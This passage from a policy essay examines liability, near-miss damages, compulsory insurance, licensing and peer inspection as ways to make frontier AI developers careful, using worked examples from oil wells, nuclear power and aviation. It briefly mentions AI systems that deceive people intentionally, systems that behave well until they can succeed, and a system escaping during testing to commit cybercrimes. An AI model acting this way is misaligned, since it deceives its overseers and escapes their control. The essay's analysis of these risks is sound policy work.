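Suppose lawmakers set M at $10 million and F at 3, and a court finds three of these conditions in the clinical trial. The developer would owe ($10 million + $10 million) × 3³, or $540 million. A fourth condition would raise the sum to $1.62 billion, and all eight would raise it to about $131 billion.

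The formula makes damages more predictable, but someone still has to estimate how much these conditions raise the risk of a catastrophe in order to set F. Jurors would also have to decide whether a system deceived people intentionally, and each finding that it did would triple the damages. Hanson intends the policy for people who disagree about the danger. If near misses never occur, a developer pays no damages, though it still has to buy the insurance. Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic about AI than Hanson, said he could see the policy helping if it were enforced worldwide.

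One commenter on *Foom Liability* objected that liability covers harms, not risks, and that nobody had described a harm short of extinction for which a victim could sue. The clinical trial is such a case. But the objection does apply to near misses that hurt nobody, such as a deception that an engineer discovers in time, because they leave no victim to sue. The fixed sum M in Hanson's formula would make even a nearly harmless event expensive if somebody had the right to sue over it.

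### How often near misses must lead to judgments

A near-miss judgment cannot take more than the firm owns either. The careless firm with $10 billion has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. To make it pay that much on average, courts have to collect $10 billion at least once in ten years:

yearly chance of a judgment × $10 billion ≥ 0.001 × $1 trillion

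yearly chance of a judgment ≥ 0.1

More generally, the ratio of judgments to catastrophes has to be at least the ratio of the harm to the firm's assets, which here is 100. If judgments are rarer than that, the firm can't be made to pay for the whole risk, however large the jury's award. The next table assumes that every judgment takes the firm's full $10 billion and that care makes near misses ten times rarer, as it does catastrophes. It leaves out the $9 million a year that care is already worth to the firm under ordinary liability.

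| Judgments against the careless firm | Most it can expect to pay a year | Value of care to the firm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | $1 billion | $900 million |
| Once in 50 years | $200 million | $180 million |
| Once in 100 years | $100 million | $90 million |
| Once in 1,000 years | $10 million | $9 million |

In the imaginary trade where near misses are 100 times as frequent as failures, a careless practitioner has a near miss every ten years on average. That is just often enough for liability to make care worth as much to the firm as it is to society, but only if every near miss harms somebody who then sues and wins. In medicine, few errors lead to a claim. If only one near miss in ten led to a judgment, care would be worth $90 million a year to the firm, a tenth of what it is worth to society.

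A trillion dollars is also a low figure for a global failure. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use to assess safety rules, a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of human extinction is an expected loss of $80 trillion a year. To cover that, the firm would have to lose its entire $10 billion 8,000 times a year. Near-miss damages therefore fall far short of the expected loss from extinction, though the threat of losing everything once in ten years would still justify the firm spending up to $900 million a year on care.

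A judgment that takes everything a firm has also puts it out of business, much as a regulator does by closing a practice after a near miss. But the threat of a judgment can deter risk-taking before the first near miss. In the trade where any failure kills everyone, closing practices after near misses left a 52 per cent chance of catastrophe within 20 years if newcomers replaced them. If the threat made all 100 practitioners careful from the start, the chance would be 18 per cent. The threat would work only if they expected near misses, however, and the keenest developers may be the ones who believe their own systems are safest.

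### Hidden warnings and silent failures

Developers could also avoid judgments by preventing only the near misses. Suppose the careless firm makes harmful near misses ten times rarer without making a catastrophe any less likely, perhaps by keeping its system away from patients, who might sue. It saves $900 million a year in expected damages, as much as it would save by being careful. If this is cheaper than being careful, the firm will do it, and the public will lose both the damages and evidence of the danger.

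Weil acknowledges that the cheapest way to prevent small harms may do little to reduce the catastrophic risk, though he sees no strong reason to think this likely. Courts could limit the problem by awarding punitive damages only where the measures that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. This rule would not reward the firm for preventing unrelated accidents, but the jury would have to make another difficult estimate.

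A firm that expects to lose $10 billion over a near miss may conceal it by settling quietly with the victims, and this problem needs a different remedy. Heavy penalties for concealment and protection for employees who report it would help. Leniency towards firms that report their own near misses, like the leniency shown to pilots who do so, would also help, but it would reduce what firms pay for taking the risk.

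Near-miss damages cannot deter catastrophes that come without warning. Suppose that half of the risk that care removes comes from causes that never produce a near miss. Removing that half is worth $450 million a year to society but only $4.5 million to the firm, because only ordinary liability rewards the firm for doing so. The firm would therefore spend mainly on removing the other half. Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if developers are confident that warnings are unlikely, but again sees no strong reason to expect this. AI researchers disagree about how likely warnings are, and if Yudkowsky is right about systems that behave well until they can succeed, liability would deter the most dangerous failures least.

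### Making competitors pay

Liability is limited partly because it draws on the assets of a single firm. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Gil Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the other leading developers should have to pay the rest. He models this on the American state funds through which insurers cover a failed insurer's obligations. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was.

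Suppose there are ten firms with $10 billion each, which together makes $100 billion, a tenth of the trillion-dollar harm. If one of them becomes careful, it still saves only $9 million a year, but the other nine save $81 million between them. The nine therefore have a reason to inspect it, press it to take more care and share their safety tools with it. Gil Friedman hopes that this common interest would let companies agree on safety practices and audits in a race where each fears falling behind by being careful. Competitors also know far more about the technology than a regulator does.

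Peer pressure may be weak, because each of the nine other firms would save only $9 million and might leave inspection to the rest. Ten firms also cannot cover every disaster. Gil Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 160 times the firms' combined assets.

Sharing the cost could also make a firm more careless, since its competitors would pay for part of the harm. Gil Friedman would normally make the firm exhaust its own assets first, so that it loses at least as much as it would under ordinary liability. He allows exceptions, such as when the firm is close to an important safety advance and its bankruptcy would endanger others. He adds that judgment-proof firms already leave the excess cost to the public, and that competitors are better able than the public to object.

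Gil Friedman suggests that the law measure risk with a formula based on a company's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Those figures are easy to check, but they measure a developer's size and are a poor guide to how careful it is. A company that doubled its spending on safety but stayed the same size would owe the same share as before. The formula would also need to measure precautions, and somebody would have to inspect them.

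Shared liability alone does nothing about a global failure, because it applies only after the catastrophe. A legislature could combine it with near-miss damages. If all ten firms were liable for each judgment, courts could collect up to $100 billion, and one judgment every 100 years would be enough to charge the industry for one careless firm's risk. But the other nine firms would pay punitive damages for another firm's conduct, which a court might find even harder to accept than a ratio of 200 to 1.

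Both proposals also depend on courts being able to reach the developers. Weil notes that a treaty requiring countries, particularly the United States and China, to enforce each other's judgments would do much to solve this, but may not be feasible. Liability also becomes less effective if a government takes over AI development, because the government then both creates the risk and decides whether anyone can sue.

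## Compulsory insurance and shared liability

Under ordinary liability, taking care was worth $9 million a year to a firm with $10 billion in assets but $900 million to society. Compulsory insurance narrows this gap because the firm pays a premium every year, whether or not anything goes wrong, and the policy can cover far more than the firm owns.

Suppose the law requires the firm to carry $200 billion of cover, and any accident would use up all of it. A fair premium, meaning one that just pays for the expected claims, is the yearly chance of an accident multiplied by the cover:

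careless firm: 0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million a year

careful firm: 0.0001 × $200 billion = $20 million a year

Care now saves the firm $180 million a year, 20 times as much as before. That is still only a fifth of what care is worth to society, because the insurance covers only a fifth of the $1 trillion of damage in the example. Trout doubts that a liability limit much above $200 billion would make AI developers more careful, and expects it to reduce their activity instead.

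The premium can partly correct risk-taking when accidents are too rare to do so. In the trade where accidents were rare and local, careless practices grew 2 per cent a year faster than careful ones and made up 59 per cent of the activity after 20 years. The extra $180 million in premium is 1.8 per cent of the careless firm's assets. If the firm would otherwise have reinvested that money, its growth advantage falls to 0.2 per cent a year, and the careless share after 20 years is 50.5 per cent. With cover of about $212 billion, the careless share would stop growing, even though accidents would be just as rare.

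Insurance also weakens the winner's curse, because a firm that underestimates its own risk still has to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate. Insurers competing for customers can also underestimate risk, but Trout notes that they tend to charge extra for uncertain risks, probably to protect themselves against this mistake.

### What the insurer has to do

Premiums reward care only if the insurer can see it. If half the firms are careless and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge all of them $110 million. A firm then saves nothing by being careful, and because its own assets are no longer at risk, it has less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard.

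When accidents are this rare, a clean record is weak evidence that a firm is careful, so the insurer has to inspect. Suppose its inspectors judge 80 per cent of firms correctly. The fair premium is then $164 million for a firm they judge careless and $56 million for one they judge careful. Because some firms are misjudged, a careless firm pays $142 million on average and a careful one $78 million. Being careful therefore saves a firm about $65 million, only 36 per cent of what it would save if the inspectors were always right.

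Insurers usually limit moral hazard with a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. This does little when accidents are rare. A deductible of $1 billion raises the value of care to the firm by only $900,000 a year, because the firm expects to pay it very rarely.

The insurer must also charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them. When insurance is compulsory, a firm that is refused cover has to close, just as if it had lost its licence, unless another insurer accepts it. A lenient insurer, like a careless practitioner, can win customers for years before a claim exposes its mistake.

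Finally, the insurer must be able to pay. An insurer with only $20 billion could sell $200 billion policies at a tenth of the fair price and still break even on average, because it could never lose more than $20 billion. Its customers would then save only $18 million a year by taking care. Even an honest insurer needs a lot of capital from the start. If it insured all 100 practitioners in the trade, it would collect $11 billion a year and need 18 years to save enough for one claim. There is a 63 per cent chance that an accident would happen before then.

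### Texas oil and gas wells

Texas tested a modest form of compulsory cover on its oil and gas producers. Producers are supposed to plug old wells to keep them from contaminating groundwater, but a small firm could go bankrupt and leave its wells to the state. A law passed in 2001 required every producer to have a bond, under which an insurer or bank pays the state if the producer fails to clean up. Until then, producers could, among other options, pay a fee of 3 per cent of the bond's value, according to a Texas Legislature bill analysis. McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* gives the bond for a firm with up to ten wells as $25,000, so the fee was $750 however careful the firm was.

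According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the way Texas introduced the requirement to measure its effects. Each firm needed a bond when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months and firms could not change them, so he could compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not yet need them. Boomhower's online appendix gives the percentage of firms that left the industry in each year, starting in March:

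| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Some of the small firms' wells went to other producers. Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, 15.6 per cent of leases changed hands that year, compared with 9.0 per cent in the years before and after. The smallest four-fifths of firms also cut their output by about 5 per cent.

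Pollution fell as well. After the change, firms leaving the industry abandoned about three unplugged wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter, almost entirely among small firms. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69 per cent per active drilling rig. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such change, as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was 51 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

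Both selection and deterrence seem to have contributed. The American Economic Association reports that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market and that practices improved. But the bonds also favored richer firms, since a careful firm with little money would have paid more than a rich one with the same safety record. Some of the firms that left may therefore have been poor rather than careless.

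Despite the improvement, Texas had more than 12,000 orphaned wells by April 2026, 37 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). A campaigner quoted there blames the sale of ageing wells to ever smaller companies. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found a similar pattern across the United States, where wells that earn little are especially likely to pass to firms with low revenues, and wells that change hands are less likely to be plugged. A bond of $25,000 for ten wells comes to $2,500 a well, so owners still have plenty to gain from avoiding the rest of the plugging cost.

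The Texas bonds covered harms that are local and fairly common, and insurers could look up a driller's past violations. Insurers have no such record for catastrophic risk, which matters most, in an industry that has never had a catastrophe.

### Nuclear power and rocket launches

American nuclear power companies share the cost of one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor's owner accepts all liability to the public for an accident there and gives up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out who would pay:

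| Part of the damage | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second layer | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5 per cent more |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. They have never had to pay. The most expensive accident so far, at Three Mile Island, cost the insurers about $71 million.

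One pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the private layer. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.22 per cent of the cover, about twice the rate the careless firm pays in the $200 billion example, though the premium also has to pay for small claims and the insurers' expenses. The pool sends its own engineers to inspect the plants.

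The second layer does not directly reward an owner for being careful, because the charge is the same for every reactor. An owner that cuts the yearly chance of an accident that would exhaust the fund from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent saves itself about $149,000 a year in expected charges and saves the other owners about $14 million. The other owners therefore have a strong reason to watch it, and nuclear companies do inspect one another. Competing AI developers would have a similar reason under Gil Friedman's proposal.

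Critics call the $16.3 billion limit a subsidy, because owners do not pay in full for the worst accidents they could cause. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion, about half as much. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of money, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

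The law also treats small reactors leniently. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of private cover and would owe nothing to the second layer, which applies only to reactors of 100 megawatts or more. A smaller reactor may well do less damage, but the rule takes no account of how carefully its operator runs it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration sets how much insurance a rocket company must buy for each launch. It estimates the "maximum probable loss", which for the public means the largest loss with at least a one in 10 million chance of happening. The company must insure against that sum, up to $500 million. The government undertakes to pay for losses above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, if Congress provides the money. Launching over the ocean instead of near a city lowers the estimate, so a company can save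 money on insurance by choosing the safer route.

The rule excludes any failure less likely than one in 10 million, however bad it would be. This makes sense for rockets, because one rocket's wreckage can do only limited damage. But if a failure would kill everyone, a risk just below that threshold would still amount to almost 800 expected deaths per launch, and the company would not have to insure against any of them.

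### A price on dangerous research

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed charging laboratories for the risk of their work on dangerous pathogens. In 2012 several groups reported creating strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while opponents feared an accident would start one. The US government commissioned a study, which put numbers on many of the risks but described the benefits only in words.

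Farquhar and colleagues would leave the benefits to the scientists who review grant applications, since they already compare uncertain benefits with costs. Risk experts would estimate the expected harm and add it to the cost of the project. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an experiment has a one in a million chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people, and that each life is valued at $10 million:

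0.000001 × 10 million × $10 million = $100 million

A laboratory that wanted $2 million for the experiment would in effect be asking for $102 million. Reviewers would probably ask whether it could answer the same question with a weaker virus.

One way to set the price is to make laboratories buy liability insurance. Insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk, so they have a reason to estimate it accurately, and laboratories would look for safety measures that lower their premiums. The law would have to hold laboratories liable even without proof of negligence. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at Pirbright in England. The authorities could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so farmers, consumers and the government bore the costs.

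No insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so Farquhar and colleagues would cap liability and rely on regulators for the most extreme risks. They also warn against copying the nuclear system too closely, because reactor owners do not set aside money for the second layer in advance. The owners would have to pay after a disaster that might have damaged the whole industry. Farquhar and colleagues instead suggest catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up the money beforehand and lose it if the disaster happens.

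The other way is for a public body to estimate the risk and charge the laboratory directly. The charge could cover the danger that terrorists would use published results, for which a court could hardly hold the laboratory liable. The government's study concluded that the risks from malicious acts in general looked at least as large as those from accidents, though it did not quantify the risk from published information. But officials would not lose money if their estimates were wrong, and laboratories would lobby them for lower charges.

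Both methods could discourage laboratories from reporting accidents and near misses. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a report, or leaving recent accidents out of the official estimate. Either rule would encourage learning but weaken selection somewhat, because a laboratory that had many near misses would pay no more than one that had few.

### When insurance reduces harm

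In his December 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout gives a general account of when insurance makes an industry safer. He works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, though he says the company did not pay for the research.

In his account, firms may take too little care before they insure because they have too few assets, expect a government bailout, face fierce competition or have overconfident managers. Insurance creates moral hazard, but insurers can counter it with inspections, prices based on risk, safety conditions and research. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes. If firms were already taking the right amount of care, insurers could only make things worse.

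Trout expects insurers to help least when a product injures the customers who bought it, because customers already put some pressure on the manufacturer. He sees the most potential for insurers to help with rare accidents that do more than $100 million of damage to outsiders, such as a reactor meltdown or an AI system that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. He does not try to measure how much harm insurance would prevent.

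Competition can keep insurers from fulfilling that potential. Safety research benefits every insurer, including those that did not pay for it, so each tends to do too little. American car insurers overcame this by jointly funding an institute that tests how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Trout recommends that one specialised insurer, ideally owned by its customers, cover a few large AI developers against catastrophes. He would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because it would be paying premiums to itself.

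In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from insurance against hacking. Cyber insurers have often relied on questionnaires instead of inspecting a customer's systems. After a breach, lawyers may also discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, in case the victims' lawyers obtain the report. Trout accepts that insurers have sometimes helped customers escape liability this way, but argues that it would happen less if developers had to pay regardless of fault, because a written report would then do them less harm in court.

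Insurers of AI catastrophes would have almost no claims to learn from, unlike cyber insurers, who have had many. This supports Schwarcz and Wolff. The size of the policies supports Trout, because a $5 million inspection would be only 2.5 per cent of a $200 million premium, though it makes no sense for a small business paying $50,000 a year for cover. Neither side gives much reason to think that insurers would make AI developers careful if they had to compete for customers who buy cover voluntarily, and Trout himself thinks lawmakers would have to intervene.

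### What insurers cover for AI

Insurers have so far been more willing to exclude AI from ordinary policies than to offer large amounts of cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for claims against directors and professionals that involve any use of AI.

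Specialist policies mostly cover smaller commercial losses. Munich Re insures companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised, and some insurers at Lloyd's of London began in 2025 to cover losses caused by chatbot errors. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only 0.15 per cent of the $200 billion in the example. Neither the European AI Act nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to buy more cover.

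Insurance exclusions put some pressure on developers, since a company without cover risks its own money. But they apply to a whole technology, so careful developers lose their cover along with careless ones. Exclusions also don't make developers any less judgment-proof.

### The part nobody can insure

A government could charge for risks that no insurer would accept. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, set using a survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would be paid more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted, a method meant to reward honesty when nobody can check the truth. The method could reveal what experts really believe, but they might all be wrong.

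A risk-based fee would improve on the old federal fees for nuclear plants, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output and so gave owners no reason to run it more carefully. Trout concedes that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. For those risks, the fee is a tax, and it works only because the developer pays it before any catastrophe.

If the full tax valued each life at $10 million, a firm that could afford $1 billion a year could pay for at most a one in 80 million yearly risk of extinction. Any developer with a higher risk would have to stop, so the tax would effectively be a ban based on a risk estimate that nobody could verify.

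Private insurance premiums do not include the risk of global failure. Suppose two developers each have $200 billion of cover. The first has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that uses up its cover and a 0.01 per cent chance of destroying humanity. For the second, these probabilities are reversed. An insurer has to pay for an accident that uses up the cover but will never receive a claim if humanity is destroyed, so it charges the first developer $200 million and the second $20 million, although the second is ten times as likely to destroy humanity.

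Premiums reflect a developer's risk of causing a global failure only to the extent that insurable accidents and global failures have the same causes. Suppose that, in the trade where any failure kills everyone, premiums for smaller accidents lead all the careless practitioners to take care. If that removed all of their extra risk, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years would fall from 67 to 18 per cent. If half of the extra risk came from causes that never produce an insurable accident, the chance would fall only to 48 per cent.

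## Certification, licensing and peer inspection

An insurer can make carelessness expensive, but an examiner who can refuse applicants can keep careless practitioners out of a trade altogether. Of all the remedies, this comes closest to selection by accidents because it changes who practises, but nobody has to be hurt first.

Examinations differ in what happens to someone who fails. A voluntary certificate shows customers that a practitioner met a standard, and anyone who fails can carry on without one. The law requires a licence, so a practitioner who loses it has to stop. An auditor compares a practitioner's conduct with a rule, or with the practitioner's own promises, and writes a report, but somebody else has to act on it. In peer inspection, firms in the same trade examine one another, and a firm that does badly faces whatever pressure the others can exert.

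### What a test can achieve

Suppose that all 100 practitioners in the imaginary trade, half of them careless, have to pass a test. It fails 90 per cent of the careless and passes 95 per cent of the careful. On average, 5 careless and 47.5 careful practitioners remain:

careless share = 5 / (5 + 47.5) ≈ 9.5%

Frequent accidents, at yearly rates of 1 per cent for careful people and 10 per cent for careless ones, would take about 24 years to reduce the careless share this far. The trade would have 56 accidents in that time, 11 of which would end careful practices, whereas the test wrongly turns away two or three careful people. Rare accidents would take about 2,500 years.

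A test can also change the mix where any failure would kill everyone, which accidents can never do. At the rare rates of 0.01 and 0.1 per cent, the expected number of catastrophes in 20 years becomes:

20 × (47.5 × 0.0001 + 5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.195

The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.195), or about 18 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without a test. Part of the improvement comes from having fewer practitioners, so the last column of the table assumes that newcomers who pass the same test bring the number back to 100:

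| Test | Careless share of those who pass | Chance of catastrophe within 20 years | The same, with 100 practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Fails 5% of everyone | 50% | 65% | 67% |
| Fails half the careless, 5% of the careful | 34% | 45% | 56% |
| Fails 90% of the careless, 5% of the careful | 9.5% | 18% | 31% |

These figures hold only if people stay as careful as they were on the day of the test. If 5 per cent of the careful practitioners became careless each year and nobody tested them again, 46 per cent of those who had passed the best of these tests would be careless after ten years.

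### Telling a good test from a bad one

An examiner cannot tell which row of the table a test belongs in from the proportion of people who fail it. The test that catches half the careless practitioners would fail 27.5 per cent of this trade, but the better test would fail the same proportion of a trade in which only about a quarter of practitioners were careless.

If failures were local, accidents among those who pass would eventually show whether they had passed the weaker or the better test. Ruling out the weaker test with 95 per cent confidence would take about 7,300 practitioner-years without an accident, or 73 years for 100 practitioners. Even with the better test, they would have only a one-in-four chance of avoiding an accident for that long. If failures are global, the only evidence people have is their own survival. After 20 safe years, someone who initially thought the two tests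 equally likely should put the chance that they have the better one at 60 per cent.

A regulator can test examiners by submitting work with deliberate faults and counting how many they find. If they find all of the first 29, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 90 per cent of faults like those.

Two inspection teams can also check each other's work. Suppose each team, working separately, lists 40 faults at a plant, and 32 faults are on both lists. The second team found 80 per cent of the faults the first team found, so it probably found about 80 per cent of all the faults at the plant. Since it found 40, the total is probably about 50. Together the teams found 48 and missed about two. But if both teams tend to overlook the same kind of fault, their lists will agree closely even though they have missed many more than two.

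Neither method reveals a danger that nobody has thought of. In June 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that the industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted when the aircraft left the ash cloud, and it landed safely in Jakarta.

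### Whether licences make a trade better

Economists have studied occupational licensing by comparing places with stricter and looser rules. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) found that US Air Force recruits from states with stricter requirements for dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dentists in those states charged more. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) found that when American states and cities began to require licences for midwives in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths fell by roughly 7 per cent.

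These results are compatible, because a first licensing law can exclude people with no training, while a stricter law for a trade whose members already have years of training may mainly exclude competitors. Many licences also require a test of knowledge at the start of a career but no check on how carefully people work in the decades that follow. The American doctors with five or more paid malpractice claims had all been licensed, and more than nine in ten kept practising. Licensing removes careless people later on only if the issuing authority is willing to revoke their licences.

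Economists could measure these effects because tooth decay is common and deaths in childbirth used to be, but nobody can make the same comparison for a licence meant to prevent something that has never happened.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, their body for peer inspection, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 showed them the danger of not sharing information about problems at their plants. In September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a stuck valve much like the one at Three Mile Island 18 months later, but its operators regained control. According to the Belfer Center's *Public Policy Recommendations from the Control Room of the Three Mile Island*, neither the plant's owner nor the reactor's manufacturer nor the regulator told the rest of the industry.

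Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* treats the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a surprising success for self-regulation. The institute's inspectors grade each plant and report in person to the company's chief executive. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years the institute persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had solved particular safety problems. Membership is voluntary, but Trout notes that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to belong. A company that left the institute would therefore have to replace that insurance.

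The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a hard test of this pressure. In December 1984 the institute's inspectors found that standards were declining and told senior executives at Philadelphia Electric, which operated the plant. A year later they put the plant in their lowest category. They raised it by one category in late 1986, and the plant kept running throughout. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

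Those reports came from six General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its operators more professional. They went to the commission after telling the company's managers had no effect. In later interviews, witnesses described operators playing video games and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

The institute's inspectors returned in September 1987 and put the plant in the lowest category again. In January 1988 the institute's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board. He listed 31 events since 1984 and objected that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have answered for the failure. He also asked the company to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the commission. Austin (1988), forwarding the letter to the commission for the company, wrote that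 senior management accepted full responsibility. Trout describes a utility, apparently Philadelphia Electric, whose two top executives lost their posts.

Peer inspectors identified a failing plant operator more than two years before the shutdown, without an accident. But the institute could not close the plant itself, and it learned how badly the control-room operators had behaved only after the contractors had gone to the government. Pate thought the company was now adding so many outside monitors that its own managers would feel less responsible. He suspected, perhaps rightly, that the operators had behaved worse because they resented the General Electric engineers, but without those engineers the plant might have kept running.

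According to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to the institute, and the country has had no nuclear accident since 1979. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The industry has run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then. If the true rate of core damage were one in 10,000 reactor-years, the commission's benchmark, the chance of no core damage over that period would be 64 per cent. At twice that rate, it would still be 41 per cent.

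Unexpected shutdowns are a better measure than meltdowns because they are far more common. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled the effects of the plant owners' institute in 1998 and concluded that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. An official of the owners' institute told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Being careful therefore saves owners money even in years without a major accident, which makes it easier for a voluntary body to keep its members.

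New companies have not yet seen those savings. Of nine firms in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined the institute's programme for suppliers by April 2026, though some of the others said they might. The commission has given the institute some oversight of training, and its chairman has defended a plan for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument would not apply to firms outside the institute. Lochbaum, a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had earlier argued that the industry's self-assessments could not replace the commission's engineering inspections, partly because workers' biases can affect what they choose to examine.

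The institute also keeps its reports confidential. Ellis, who once led it, says this is one reason it works, because companies are more open with inspectors who will not publish what they find. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades are fair.

### Boeing as its own examiner

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, control software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft but delegated much of the work to Boeing. The Belfer Center attributes this delegation to regulators' shortage of staff and money. It adds that Boeing sold a crucial cockpit indicator as an optional extra.

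Before the crash in Indonesia, another crew had a similar malfunction on the same aircraft and regained control. The aviation authority did not alert other users of the 737 MAX to this near miss at the time.

Delegation has an advantage because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than any official does, but their careers depend on the company whose work they judge. The Belfer Center's commentary appeared less than three weeks after the second crash, too early to establish how much delegation had contributed to the crashes.

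Accidents eventually corrected the certification of the 737 MAX. Airlines flew the plane so often that a design mistake caused two accidents within five months, and authorities then grounded it. If the same mistake had caused only one accident in a century, the certificate could have remained in force for decades.

### Who pays the certifier

A certifier is usually paid by the firm it examines, and a firm that expects to fail can look for a more lenient certifier. Suppose a certifier earns $1 million a year from each careless client it wrongly passes, and each such client has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an accident that year. Passing the client would lose the certifier money on average only if an accident cost the certifier more than $1 billion. Few certifiers own that much, so most are judgment-proof too.

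A certifier with ten careless clients has an 82 per cent chance of going 20 years without an accident among them. With ten careful clients, the chance is 98 per cent. Most of the lenient certifiers can therefore advertise the same perfect record as strict ones, and they will find it easier to attract clients. Rare accidents fail to weed out careless certifiers for the same reason that they fail to weed out careless practitioners, and if the failure is global, no certifier is penalised for a mistake.

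Re-examination reveals a certifier's mistakes sooner. If independent examiners found one in ten wrong passes each year, a penalty of just over $10 million would make leniency unprofitable.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such changes work. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some measurements. The auditors then reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

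Anyone with the right equipment could repeat the smoke measurements in Gujarat. An examiner who rechecks a judgement about a rare catastrophe can find out whether the first examiner was dishonest or skipped a step, but cannot easily tell whether they share a mistaken idea of what is dangerous.

### Audits of AI developers

Several American schemes from 2026 apply these methods to AI. Most of them check whether a developer does what it has promised.

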